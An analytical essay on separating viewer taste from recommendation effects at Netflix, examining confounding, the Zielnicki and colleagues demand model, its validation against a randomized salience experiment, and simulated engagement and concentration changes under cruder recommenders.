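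The assumption fails if the recommender uses a sign of taste that the analyst can't see. Suppose half of a group of otherwise identical users searched for A yesterday. The searchers have a 3% chance of playing it and a 59% chance of watching nothing, and the others have chances of 1% and 60%. The recommender recommends A only to the searchers, and the recommendation has no effect. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the analyst would again calculate a β of 1.1, although the true value is zero. The analyst would also underestimate how much the searchers like A, because the −4.09 comes only from people who hadn't searched for it.

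The bias can also be downward. Vlontzos and colleagues designed a policy for Spotify that withholds a recommendation when the listener will probably find the music anyway. If an analyst couldn't see the signals behind such a policy, the keenest listeners would be in the unexposed group and the estimate of β would be too low.

Logged probabilities solve this problem. If the recommender gave searchers a 90% chance of seeing A and everyone else a 10% chance, weights based on those probabilities would correct for the searches even if the analyst didn't know about them. An analyst who uses leftover variation has to know about the searches and adjust for them.

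Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, offer a way to do this with less logging. Their method needs the title the user saw, one title she could have seen instead, and the relative probability of the two, so that each pair of titles serves as a small experiment on one user.

For example, a recommender might select a thriller and a comedy for a user and then show one at random. Among users with such a pair, the analyst compares those who saw the thriller with those who saw the comedy. Because chance decided which one each user saw, the two groups' tastes should match on average, including tastes that nobody recorded. Users whose two candidates were both thrillers drop out, because they would have seen a thriller either way. An ordinary regression would include these users, who are probably the biggest thriller fans.

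If the recommender is more likely to show one title in the pair, the analyst weights by the inverse of the shown title's probability, as before. If that probability is unknown, Athey and colleagues suggest rerunning the recommender with the same inputs until the genre the user saw has come up, say, five times. If that takes 20 runs, the weight is 20/5 = 4, and this estimate is correct on average. However, the recommender must not have changed in the meantime, and companies often update theirs. The alternative title must also have had a real chance of appearing, which excludes a runner-up that lost under a fixed rule.

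The method estimates the effect of showing this recommender's thriller picks instead of its comedy picks. That includes the effect of any other differences between them, such as better-known actors, so this is a slightly different question from the one about β. To study one title, the analyst would use pairs containing it and compare its plays when it did and didn't appear.

The unseen title also provides a test for hidden signals. An unseen title can't have caused a play through the recommendation, so if its features still help to predict plays after accounting for the title the user saw, the recommender was probably selecting on taste. In a worked example by Athey and colleagues, adjusting for recorded tastes removes this false effect if the recommender selected on those tastes, but not if it selected on a trait the analyst couldn't observe.

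## How does the Netflix demand model split taste from recommendation?

Zielnicki and colleagues use leftover variation of this kind to separate taste from recommendation. They published their model in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2026, after circulating an earlier version in November 2025. The data cover about two million American subscribers, 7,000 titles and 35 days. On day t, user i attaches this utility to title j:

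u(i,j,t) = A(i,t)·B(j) + β₁·Billboard + β₂·Top25 + β₃·Top100 + ε(i,j,t).

B(j) is a list of numbers, called traits here, that describe the title. A(i,t) lists the weight the user puts on each trait that day. Multiplying each weight by its trait and adding the results gives her intrinsic preference for the title.

The next three terms make up the recommendation bonus. Billboard equals 1 if the title fills the large slot at the top of her homepage, and 0 otherwise. Top25 and Top100 work the same way for the first 25 and first 100 positions. The bonuses are separate because she is much more likely to notice a title on the billboard than one ten rows down.

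If w(i,j,t) stands for everything in the utility except the random term ε, the chance that she plays title j is

Pr(j) = exp w(i,j,t) / [1 + Σ exp w(i,k,t)].

Engagement is the sum of a viewer's chances of choosing each title, or 1 − 1/[1 + Σ exp w(i,k,t)]. The sum covers the whole catalogue because she can search for titles that aren't on her homepage. In this model, a recommendation therefore makes a title more attractive but doesn't affect whether she can choose it.

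The catalogue is so large that if 40% of users play something on a given day, the average title gets only one play per 17,500 users, which corresponds to a utility of about −9.3. A recommendation bonus of 0.81 would raise the rate to one play per 7,800 users. So a recommendation adds little to the chance of a play in absolute terms, unless the user already likes the title much more than an average one.

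### Learning a title's traits from its viewers

Economists usually describe products by characteristics they can list, such as a car's size and horsepower. The obvious equivalents for films, genre and cast, predict viewing poorly. A few titles attract an outsized share of viewing, and two romantic comedies with equally famous stars can have very different audiences.

Zielnicki and colleagues instead estimate the traits from people's choices. If the same viewers tend to play two titles, the model assigns those titles similar traits. Without any label for dating shows, it places *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from the action film *Faster*.

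The results also show similarities between titles that a cast list would miss. On a scale where 1 means identical traits and 0 means unrelated ones, *Despicable Me 4* scores 0.73 with *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* but only 0.60 with *Minions*, a film from the same franchise. Children's titles and documentaries form their own clusters, while most other genres overlap substantially.

The individual traits have no fixed meaning because the predictions depend only on the products of traits and weights. Doubling every trait and halving every weight, for example, would leave the predictions unchanged.

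This approach builds on *Revealed Preference at Scale* (Kallus and Udell, 2015), which combined the logit with the methods recommenders use to fill gaps in ratings tables. Estimating a separate taste for every user and title at Netflix would take 14 billion numbers. With, say, 50 traits per title, 350,000 numbers would describe the whole catalogue. Kallus and Udell prove that if tastes have this simple structure, the number of choices an analyst needs to observe grows more slowly than the number of customer-item pairs.

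However, their proof assumes that the seller picks each customer's set of options at random. They acknowledge this limitation but expect the method to work on other data too, because similar methods have worked in practice. Their bound on the error also grows with the number of options to the power of 1.5. Going from 10 options to 7,000 multiplies the bound by more than 18,000, so the theorem guarantees very little about a choice from the whole Netflix catalogue.

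Non-random recommendations could also distort the traits. If the recommender keeps showing two series to the same people, those people will watch both more often. The bonuses are supposed to account for this, but if they are too small, the overlap in audience will look like shared taste even though the recommender partly caused it.

### Turning a viewing history into current tastes

The model calculates A(i,t) from the sequence of titles a user has already watched. A separate, fixed list of weights for each of two million users would take a lot of memory and miss changes in what people want to watch.

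The model first passes the traits of each past title through a small neural network, which transforms them and gives the title an attention weight that determines how much it counts today. The model then adds up the weighted traits and passes the result through a second network, whose output is A(i,t). The model uses only titles from earlier days, so today's choice can't help to predict itself.

A simplified example uses two traits, romance and suspense, and omits the networks' other transformations. Suppose a user has watched a dating show with traits (2, 0), a thriller with traits (0, 2), and then another dating show with traits (2, 0). If the attention weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, her tastes are the weighted average of these traits, (1.6, 0.4). A new dating show with traits (1, 0) then has a utility 1.2 higher than a new thriller with traits (0, 1), so she is exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3 times as likely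 to play the dating show.

She plays the thriller anyway. The attention weights might now be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which changes her tastes to (0.6, 0.8). Tomorrow she will be about 1.2 times as likely to choose another thriller with traits (0, 1) as another dating show with traits (1, 0).

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate the traits, the networks and the bonuses together, using the values that make the observed choices most likely. Two users with the same history have the same A(i,t). If a title appears on only one of their homepages, the bonus is the only way the model can explain a difference in how often such users play it. This is the log-odds comparison from the previous section, applied to millions of users and thousands of titles.

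### Does the history capture enough?

The November 2025 version stressed that Netflix's recommender includes deliberate randomness. In March 2026, Kellogg Insight similarly described routine experiments that randomise parts of the homepage. The June 2026 version more cautiously calls the variation observational and assumes conditional exogeneity, meaning that a user's homepage is unrelated to any part of her taste that her viewing history doesn't predict.

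The newer wording is easier to defend. Exploration may well explain some of the differences between the homepages of users with the same history, but the differences could also have other sources, not all of them harmless.

Delay is probably one of the harmless sources of variation in recommendations. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, write that many services save time and money by storing recommendations and refreshing them later. In their tests at Netflix, using 48-hour-old output reduced ranking accuracy by 41% for short-term viewing. If part of the homepage works this way, two users with the same history might see different titles tonight because one page is a few hours older. That difference should have little to do with what either user feels like watching.

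Extra signals about taste are more worrying. On its help pages, Netflix says its recommendations also depend on ratings, the time of day, the device, preferred languages and how long a member watched each title. New members can pick a few titles they like before they have watched anything. Notes on a talk by a Netflix engineer (AI Engineer, 2025) list the location, page and row of each interaction among the inputs to a newer Netflix model.

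The model that Xu and colleagues describe trains on two trillion records of behaviour per cycle, each combining an action with its context and information about the title. Their model is more recent than the viewing data in the demand model, so we can't tell from it exactly what the recommender used when those data were collected. But a list of watched titles leaves out a lot of what Netflix can use.

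Suppose two households have the same viewing history, but the recommender shows a cartoon to the one using a tablet at 5 p.m. and a thriller to the one using a television at 10 p.m. The demand model would credit the recommendations with some plays that would have happened without them.

The size of this error depends on how well the hidden signal predicts viewing. Suppose half the users with the same history would play a title 2% of the time and the other half 1%, and that recommending it has no effect.

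| Share of keener half who see it | Share of other half who see it | Plays if seen | Plays if not seen | Apparent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.55 |

Even perfect targeting could not raise the apparent bonus above about 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because the keener half is only twice as likely to play the title as the other half. For hidden signals to make a useless recommendation appear to triple the odds, some users would have to be at least three times as likely to play the title as others with the same history. The time of day is unlikely to account for a difference that large, but someone who searched for the title yesterday could quite plausibly be that much more likely to play it.

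Netflix could reduce the problem, because its own systems record these signals. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), from the advertising company Criteo, shows how a company can create confounding just by ignoring data it already has. In the paper's simulation, a recommender spends a day using two features of each user. Engineers then drop the second feature to keep the system simple, and train the next version on that day's log. The new version picks the wrong recommendations for some users, and clicks fall. Clicks recover a day later, once the training data come from a recommender that used only the first feature.

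Like the version that went wrong, the demand model predicts choices from fewer features than the recommender used. The remedy is to adjust for the omitted features. A useful test would be to add the device and time of day to A(i,t) and check whether the bonuses shrink.

A more ambitious approach infers the missing signals from the recommendations themselves. If a homepage is suddenly full of cartoons, the recommender probably used some sign that a child is watching. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) proposes a similar method that models which films each user was exposed to and uses the result as a substitute for the hidden factors when predicting ratings.

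*Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives an example in which that method can't consistently recover users' preferences. It adds a measured proxy for the hidden factor (in one example, a user's socio-economic status). So the recommendations alone may not be enough to recover preferences, although device or time of day could serve as proxies at Netflix.

Zielnicki and colleagues respond to the concern about hidden signals by re-estimating the model on data from the salience experiment, which gives similar bonuses. How reassuring this is depends on the source of the variation in those data. The experiment randomly varied how often categories of titles appeared, but the recommender still chose titles for individual users. If most of the variation in both datasets comes from the recommender's choices, the two sets of bonuses could agree and still share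 a bias.

### The same bonus for everyone

A title in a given position gets the same bonus for every user, but the extra plays differ between users because the bonus multiplies the odds. The effects of a bonus of 0.81 are as follows.

| Chance of a play without the recommendation | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
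| 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |

Hardly any title has a 40% chance of being played by a given user on a given day, so in practice the model implies that recommendations add the most plays among the people who already like a title most. This follows from the model's formula, so fitting it to data could not show that these people respond less.

Fans could easily respond less to recommendations than casual viewers do, because a devoted fan may search for the new season on the day it comes out anyway. A casual viewer may play it only because it is on the billboard.

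In the earlier example, a service with 2,000 fans and 8,000 other users recommends a title to 90% of fans and 10% of others. Without the recommendation, fans have a 10% chance of playing it and others 1%. If the true bonus is only 0.2 for fans but 1.1 for others, the recommendation raises the chance of playing the title by about 1.9 percentage points in both groups.

An analyst who can tell the groups apart but fits the same bonus to both would estimate that bonus at about 0.67. The fitted model would put the gain at 5.6 points for fans and 1.0 for others, giving an ATT of 4.2 points, more than twice the true figure. It would also understate how much fans like the title, putting their chance of playing it without a recommendation at 6.7% instead of 10%. If fans were the more suggestible group, the errors would be in the opposite direction.

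Zielnicki and colleagues could relax the restriction by letting the bonus depend on viewing history or title, but overlap would then be poorest where the recommender targets most accurately.

The bonus also depends on the recommender. Viewers look at the first few rows partly because past recommendations have been good. Zielnicki and colleagues note that people would probably trust a worse recommender less, so its bonus would be smaller. The model doesn't include this effect, so if Netflix filled the homepage with random titles for a month, the modeled bonus would be the same on the last day as on the first.

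### One choice a day

In the model, each user makes one choice a day, either a single title or the outside option. But someone who watches a comedy over dinner and a documentary afterwards has made two choices, which may be unrelated. Because the choice probabilities must add up to one, the model treats every pair of titles as rivals. Recommending one film can therefore never make a user more likely to play another title the same day, even if the film leaves them wanting to watch the sequel.

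Xu and colleagues point out that when a user is likely to watch two titles soon, which one she watches first may be partly arbitrary. They train their recommender to predict a set of upcoming titles instead of just the next one. A demand model could similarly let users choose several titles a day, but calculating the choice probabilities would be much harder.

Counting days with a play also ignores how long people watch. A viewer who gives up after ten minutes adds as much to engagement as one who finishes a season. If recommendations mainly lead people to sample new titles, engagement could rise much more than viewing time.

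The random terms ε also leave substitution proportional for any single user, as in the plain logit, but differences between users make overall substitution more realistic.

| | Dating show A | Dating show B | Documentary | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating-show fans | 20% | 20% | 2% | 58% |
| Documentary fans | 2% | 2% | 38% | 58% |
| Average | 11% | 11% | 20% | 58% |

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the service removes dating show A. A logit fitted to the averages would predict that 12% of A's lost plays go to the other dating show and 22% to the documentary. Applying the logit to each group separately and adding up the results gives 23% for the other dating show and 6% for the documentary. This is far more sensible, because most people who would have played A are dating-show fans with little interest in documentaries.

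Kallus and Udell draw on an older result that a mixture of logits can approximate any pattern of choices if the analyst divides people into fine enough groups. The Netflix model groups people by viewing history. Substitution is still proportional within each history, so the model gives the same second choices to two people who have watched the same titles, even if only one of them is in the mood for a dating show tonight.

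### Tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form

In this model, a viewer's intrinsic preference is what she is expected to like today given everything she has watched, including titles she found through earlier recommendations. The recommendation bonus covers only the effect of today's recommendations. If the homepage introduced her to a baking show last month and she now watches one every week, her liking for the next baking show counts entirely as taste.

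Past viewing can predict today's choice because it reflects a lasting taste or because it changed what the viewer wants, an effect economists call state dependence. Suppose half of a service's users have a 30% chance of watching a dating show on any day and the other half a 10% chance, and that yesterday's viewing has no effect on today's. Of the people who watched a dating show yesterday, 25% will watch one today, compared with 19% of those who did not, a gap that comes only from differences in taste but could be mistaken for a habit.

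Random recommendations can also help separate the effect of past viewing from lasting taste. Suppose that showing a dating show to randomly chosen users yesterday raised the share who watched one from 20% to 30%. Because these users were chosen at random, lasting taste can't explain any difference between them and other users today. If 21% of them watch a dating show today, compared with 20% of other users, then ten extra plays yesterday led to one more today. The analyst must still account for today's homepage, because the recommender may respond to yesterday's plays by showing those users more dating shows.

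Zielnicki and colleagues rely on their leftover variation in this way. They also borrow an argument based on titles' finite running times from *Drip or drop*, Zeller's (2023) thesis on television streaming. A shopper can buy the same yogurt for years, which makes habit and lasting taste hard to tell apart, but a viewer who finishes a series has to pick something else. The length of the series partly determines when this happens, so her next choice is some evidence of how the series affected her tastes.

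The argument is weaker for a series whose episodes are all available at once, because viewers set their own pace and those who finish are mostly those who enjoyed it. Zeller studied limits on episode availability, which viewers cannot control, and found state dependence within a show and, less strongly, between shows.

*When Less Is More* reports a randomised field trial of release schedules on a video-on-demand platform, although Zeller considered it practically infeasible to give different users different schedules because people talk to each other about what they watch. Users who received episodes gradually were 48% more likely to keep using the platform than users who received them all at once, and they explored more of its other content. The benefit was smaller for extreme binge-watchers. Because the trial assigned schedules at random, users' prior tastes can't explain the difference.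 Some of it may come from people waiting for the next episode rather than from a change in taste.

The Netflix model can predict tonight's choice without distinguishing whether viewing history changes tastes or only reveals them. The distinction matters if someone uses the model to simulate a year with a different recommender, because users would build up different viewing histories and the model would calculate different tastes from them. That is correct if watching baking shows makes people like baking shows. If the history only reveals existing tastes, the simulation would change tastes that should have stayed the same.

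Viewers may also not know their own tastes until they have tried enough things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes from what a provider gives her. If a viewer has only seen a certain comedian in Christmas films, she can't tell whether she enjoys the comedian or the Christmas setting. More Christmas films with that comedian won't help her, and can prolong a mistaken belief. The provider can speed up her learning by varying the combinations, even if it doesn't know her preferences.

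An analyst who tries to learn her tastes from the same viewing record has the same difficulty. Exploration helps both of them.

Researchers agree less about the long-term effects. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews studies in which recommendations narrow what people choose, and simulations in which repeated exposure shapes their preferences. It also warns that the simulation results depend heavily on how researchers build the simulations.

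A field experiment gives firmer evidence that a temporary change in recommendations can have lasting effects, though perhaps not by changing tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, but late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

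The researchers' explanation is that some viewers already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely shown them any and so had little data on their interest. The campaign provided that data, and the recommender kept showing them related videos afterwards. On this explanation, the campaign changed the viewers' recommendations without changing their tastes. The Netflix model would count the extra viewing in later weeks partly as a bonus for the new recommendations and partly as intrinsic preference, since the campaign would be part of each viewer's history.

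## How can the split be checked?

A model can match each title's share of total viewing perfectly and still be badly wrong about recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues plot predicted shares against observed ones for the data they fitted, and the two match reasonably well, but this doesn't show that the split is right.

In the first worked example, either taste alone or recommendations alone could explain why exposed users played the title more often. If recommendations alone explain it, then without them everyone would play the title at the unexposed users' rate of 1.2%. Both explanations fit the log exactly, but they imply different play rates if the service stopped recommending the title.

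| Assumption | Plays with recommendations | Plays without them |
|---|---|---|
| Taste explains the whole gap | 468 | 468 |
| Recommendations explain the whole gap | 468 | 124 |
| The truth in the example | 468 | 280 |

Testing the model on viewers left out of the estimation wouldn't show whether the split is correct, because the same recommender chose their homepages. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) illustrates the problem with hotels, which are often full when prices are high because they charge more when they expect high demand. A model could predict occupancy very well and still be a terrible guide to setting prices. The paper therefore tests its model of grocery shopping on weeks when a price changed or a product went in or out of stock.

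Hospital closures provide a harsher test. In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) used records from before four natural disasters to predict where patients would go after the disasters closed six hospitals. One of their models used only each hospital's overall share of patients. It matched those shares by construction, but badly underestimated how many patients would go to the main substitutes. For every extra 10 percentage points of a closed hospital's patients that another hospital actually received, the model's shortfall grew by about 6 points. Models that also included travel time and each hospital's general appeal did better, but their shortfall still grew by almost 4 points.

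### The salience experiment

A better check is to change recommendations at random and see whether the model can predict the result. In the salience experiment, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight treatment arms of about a million people each for five weeks. Each arm had a focal category, such as unscripted shows, films or titles in a particular language. Netflix "boosted" the titles in that category by showing them more often, and "diluted" a random selection of other titles by showing them less often. These changes were about as large as those in its routine experiments.

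Zielnicki and colleagues then calculate the diversion ratio from the diluted titles to every other option. For treatment arm g and option k, the formula is

D(g→k) = [P(k, g) − P(k, control)] / Σ [P(j, control) − P(j, g)].

P(k, g) is the share of users in arm g who choose k, and the sum runs over the diluted titles. The numerator is k's gain, and the denominator is the total loss of the diluted titles. Economists call this kind of ratio of two changes a Wald estimate.

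Here is an invented example for one day, with a million users in each arm.

| Choice | Control arm | Treatment arm | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diluted titles | 200,000 | 190,000 | −10,000 | −1.0 |
| One boosted documentary | 20,000 | 22,000 | +2,000 | 0.2 |
| Other boosted titles | 180,000 | 185,000 | +5,000 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 600,000 | 603,000 | +3,000 | 0.3 |

The documentary's ratio is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and 30% of the lost plays left the platform. Each diluted title also has a ratio, which would be −0.15 for a title that lost 1,500 plays.

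The 0.2 reflects both substitution and the documentary becoming easier to notice, a change that Conlon and Mortimer rule out. This does little harm to the check, because the model can simulate both effects together, but it would matter to anyone using the ratios to judge which titles are close substitutes.

### Predicting the experiment from the control arm

To make the comparison, Zielnicki and colleagues first estimate the demand model using only the control arm. They then need the titles those users would have seen under each treatment. They can't query Netflix's recommender directly, so they train a second model to predict, from a user's viewing history, how likely the recommender is to show her each title. They use this model to fill the slots that the diluted titles lose. The demand model then calculates what each user would choose from the altered homepage, and the Wald formula converts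 the changes in plays into predicted ratios.

Across titles and the outside option, the predicted and experimental ratios have a correlation of 0.86, and the predictions account for 73% of the variation in the experimental ratios (R² = 0.73). The estimates used no choices from the treatment arms, so this is a much harder test than matching viewing shares. A version of the model designed for new titles has an R² of 0.96 for shares but only 0.65 for the experimental ratios. However, the test isn't completely independent, because Zielnicki and colleagues also used their validation results to compare specifications of the model.

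The substitute for the recommender only partly matches the recommendations that users received in the experiment. Its R² is 0.69 in the main text and 0.73 in the appendix, but the appendix figure covers only boosted titles, which may explain the difference. A simpler rule, which fills the slots with titles that the demand model predicts the user will like, has an R² of 0.62.

Errors at this stage can make the demand model look worse or better than it is. If the documentary's exposure really rose by 5 percentage points but the substitute predicts 10, the demand model will predict about twice as many extra plays as it should, even if its bonus is correct. A bonus that is too small could offset this error. Netflix could avoid the problem by giving the demand model the homepages that users in the treatment arms saw, so that any remaining errors would come from the demand model.

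### How much of the correlation is automatic?

Almost any model would predict that boosted titles gain plays and diluted ones lose them. The formula reinforces this pattern, because the ratios always add up to −1 for the diluted titles and to 1 for the rest. Pooling the two groups can therefore produce a high correlation even if the model can't predict which boosted titles gain the most.

Suppose half the titles are boosted, with an average ratio of 0.002, and half are diluted, with an average of −0.002. Within each group, both the predicted and the actual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.0008, but the predictions are no better than guesses. The pooled correlation is still

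0.002² / (0.002² + 0.0008²) = 0.86.

The real figure may not have arisen this way, but the pooled correlation can't rule it out. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes a related problem, in which a pattern found within several groups disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the groups. Separate correlations for boosted and diluted titles would be more informative.

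Popularity could add to the effect. A hit has more plays to lose than an obscure film, so a crude rule that made every gain or loss proportional to a title's current viewing might also do quite well. The outside option needs to be checked separately, because its eight points, one for each arm, could largely determine the correlation. For example, if 30% of lost plays leave the platform and the other 70% are spread over a thousand boosted titles, the ratio for the outside option is 0.3, while the average for a boosted title is 0.0007.

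Some evidence suggests that the model's detailed estimates of viewers' tastes matter. When Zielnicki and colleagues trained it on only 1% of the users, the R² fell by nearly 60%, to about 0.3, even though a badly trained model should still predict that boosting a title increases its viewing. But such a model might do worse than the crude popularity rule, so I would most like to see that rule used as a benchmark.

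Chance would also keep even a perfect model's R² below 1. If 40% of users play something each day, an average title gets about 2,000 plays in an arm of a million users over five weeks. Random variation would typically move the difference between two arms by about 60 plays, while a 5% boost would add only 100.

### Why the size of the bonus nearly cancels out

The larger problem is that a diversion ratio contains little information about how strong recommendations are. A bonus that is too large exaggerates both the plays that diluted titles lose and the plays that boosted titles gain, so most of the error cancels out in the ratio.

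Suppose a diluted title drops from 40% of a million homepages to 30%, a boosted title rises from 20% to 30%, and chance decides who sees each one. In the control arm, the diluted title gets 15,000 plays and the boosted title gets 10,000. The analyst can match those totals with a bonus of 0.81, or with a bonus of 0.41 and stronger intrinsic preferences.

| Prediction | Bonus of 0.81 | Bonus of 0.41 |
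|---|---|---|
| Plays the diluted title loses | 1,250 | 625 |
| Plays the boosted title gains | 1,000 | 455 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The predicted loss halves, but the ratio barely changes. So the model could still do well in this comparison even if hidden signs of taste had inflated all the Netflix bonuses. A simple remedy would be to compare the predicted and actual numbers of lost plays before dividing. Zielnicki and colleagues get similar bonuses from the experimental data, which is more direct evidence of the bonuses' size, though targeting may still affect it.

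The choice of statistic also matters, because a correlation stays the same if every prediction is doubled. So does R² if it is the squared correlation. Here 0.86 squared is 0.74, so the two published figures may contain almost the same information. The slope that Raval and colleagues used for hospitals would show whether the model consistently underestimates large ratios. Another option is the typical size of the error, which *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) calculates by comparing predicted second choices of books with participants' actual ones.

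### Stronger tests

The Netflix model is mainly used to predict the effects of much larger changes than the one in the salience experiment, such as replacing the whole recommender with an older algorithm or with random choices. Its accuracy on small changes is only a partial guide to its accuracy on large ones. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, studied patients' choices after disasters had closed hospitals. The best machine-learning models correctly predicted 46% of these choices, compared with 40% for a standard logit. Models that were more accurate on held-out data from before the disasters also tended to be more accurate afterwards. But the advantage of machine learning shrank among patients who were more likely to have used the closed hospital. In the area where that hospital had treated half of all patients,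 the logit was more accurate than the machine-learning models for those most likely to have gone there.

The Netflix model is a logit with a neural network inside it, so this result doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason to test the model on larger changes. Netflix already has a suitable holdback test. Aridor and colleagues report that 8.56 million subscribers took part for 60 days between February and April 2025, overlapping the 35 days of data used for the demand model. The updates increased the number of days with a play by 0.21% compared with the older recommender.

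Aridor and colleagues compare this with the demand model's estimate that returning to a type of algorithm Netflix used ten years ago would reduce engagement by 4%. A 0.21% gain every two months would have added about 13% over ten years. The pace of improvement has probably varied, and the simulated algorithm isn't an exact copy of the old recommender, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model is wrong.

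A proper test would check whether the model can predict the 0.21% gain from the homepages of both groups. If all the bonuses were twice as large as they should be, the model would predict roughly twice the gain, but the diversion ratios would mostly hide this error. The model should also predict how far viewing spread out across titles. In the holdback test, a standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays.

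A group with random recommendations would test the bonus more directly. *The Deconfounded Recommender* calls randomised test data an expensive solution, but measuring an average bonus might not take many users. Suppose Netflix filled 100 positions at random for 10,000 people over five weeks, producing 35 million exposures. At one play per 17,500, there would be about 2,000 plays if recommendations had no effect and about 6,000 if they tripled the odds. Randomising only five positions would require 200,000 people for the same number of exposures, but their homepages would stay mostly useful.

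Recommending random titles would mostly reach people who don't want them, so it would test the average effect better than the effect on the viewers a recommender normally targets. To test the effect on targeted viewers, Netflix could let the recommender choose a title as usual and then withhold it from a random half of the users selected to see it. Comparing the two halves would show how many plays the recommendation caused among the people it normally reaches, including devoted fans. If the model predicted too large an effect for fans and too small a one for casual viewers, the cause would probably be its assumption that a recommendation gives everyone an equal bonus.

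Placebo tests are easier to run but tend to be weaker. *Heterogeneous Demand Effects of Recommendation Strategies in a Mobile Application* (2021) randomly changes the records of which items the app recommended, or when, and finds that the estimated effects disappear. They would also disappear if they were caused entirely by targeting, because the randomized records are unrelated to taste. The grocery study instead moved real price changes to the wrong weeks. Of its 123 product categories, 13 failed at least one of four such tests at the 1% level, compared with about five expected by chance. Shifting homepage dates at Netflix would give results that are harder to interpret, because what a viewer watches today affects what the recommender shows her tomorrow.

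## How much viewing do recommendations cause, and for which titles?

Zielnicki and colleagues use their model to simulate what subscribers would do if Netflix replaced its recommender with a cruder one. The simulation holds each viewer's tastes and number of recommendations fixed and changes only which titles are recommended. It never recommends a title the viewer has already watched.

The first replacement picks titles at random from the whole catalogue, and engagement falls by 16%. The second recommends the most-watched titles to everyone, and engagement falls by 12%. The third uses matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each title from past viewing, then recommends the titles that match the user best. Netflix relied on this method about ten years ago, and going back to it would reduce engagement by 4%.

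If 40 in every 100 subscribers now play something on a given day, about 34 would do so with random recommendations, 35 with popular titles and 38 with matrix factorisation. The largest gain, eight percentage points of current engagement, comes from moving from popular titles to matrix factorisation. All later changes together have added four. Losing those four points would still be expensive by Netflix's internal estimates, costing about as much as the 2015 estimates implied for going from matrix factorisation back to popular titles.

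In this model, a page of random titles has almost the same effect as no recommendations. A recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of playing a title, but 100 random titles make up only 1.4% of the catalogue, so tripling their appeal adds about 3% to the sum over all titles in the logit formula. If engagement is now 40%, removing the random recommendations too would bring the total loss to about 18%.

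Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because the simulation assumes that viewers would trust a worse recommender as much as the current one. This can't matter much for random recommendations, because the loss would rise only from 16% to about 18% even if viewers ignored the page completely. It could matter far more for matrix factorisation, where the same behaviour would raise the loss from 4% to about 18%. The model also leaves out people who might open the app less often or cancel.

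Other simplifications make the estimates too high. The matrix-factorisation benchmark is a basic, untuned version that Netflix never used, so a well-built one would probably lose less than 4%. The model also keeps the appeal of every unrecommended title fixed, although viewers with a poor homepage would probably search more. And if hidden signs of taste have inflated the recommendation bonuses, all three losses are too large. The published figures may therefore not be lower bounds.

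### Why the recommender can "drive" 80% of viewing

A loss of 16% sounds small beside the claim that recommendations drive 80% of viewing, which goes back to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. Applied to the more than 97 billion hours that Netflix reported for the first half of 2026, 80% is about 78 billion hours, while 16% is about 16 billion. (The simulation covers days with a play in the United States, so the second number only gives a sense of scale.)

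Netflix subscribers start 80% of their plays from a recommendation, but switching to random recommendations would reduce plays by an estimated 16%. Suppose 100 subscribers play something tonight, 80 from a recommendation and 20 through search. With random recommendations, 16 of the 100 would watch nothing. Assuming the 20 searchers carry on as before, 64 of the 80 who used recommendations would still find something to watch, perhaps by searching or by settling for another title.

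Netflix saw this kind of switching in its own tests. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that many changes increased plays from the part of the service that changed but didn't increase total viewing, in some cases because those plays replaced plays from other parts.

The 80% also includes a lot of viewing that few people would attribute to a recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list the "continue watching" row among the recommender's algorithms, so watching the sixth episode of a series seems to count towards the 80%. The simulations leave that row unchanged.

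### How concentrated viewing becomes

A recommender could increase total viewing while sending everybody to the same few hits. Zielnicki and colleagues check for this with two indices. If s(j) is title j's share of all plays and N is the number of titles, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is

HHI = Σ s(j)²,

and the Gini coefficient is

G = (1/2N) ΣΣ |s(j) − s(k)|,

where the double sum runs over every pair of titles. The HHI is 1 if one title gets all the plays and 1/N if all titles get the same number. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all titles are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single title in a large catalogue gets everything.

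Squaring the shares makes the HHI especially sensitive to the biggest hits, as two invented catalogues of ten titles show.

| Shares of plays | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Two titles with 20% each, eight with 7.5% each | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| One title with 30%, nine with 7.8% each | 0.144 | 0.20 |

The Gini coefficient is the same in both catalogues, but the HHI is 16% higher in the one with a single large hit. Something similar happens in the Netflix simulations.

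| Replacement recommender | Change in HHI | Change in Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Popular titles | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | +37.5% | +1.1% |

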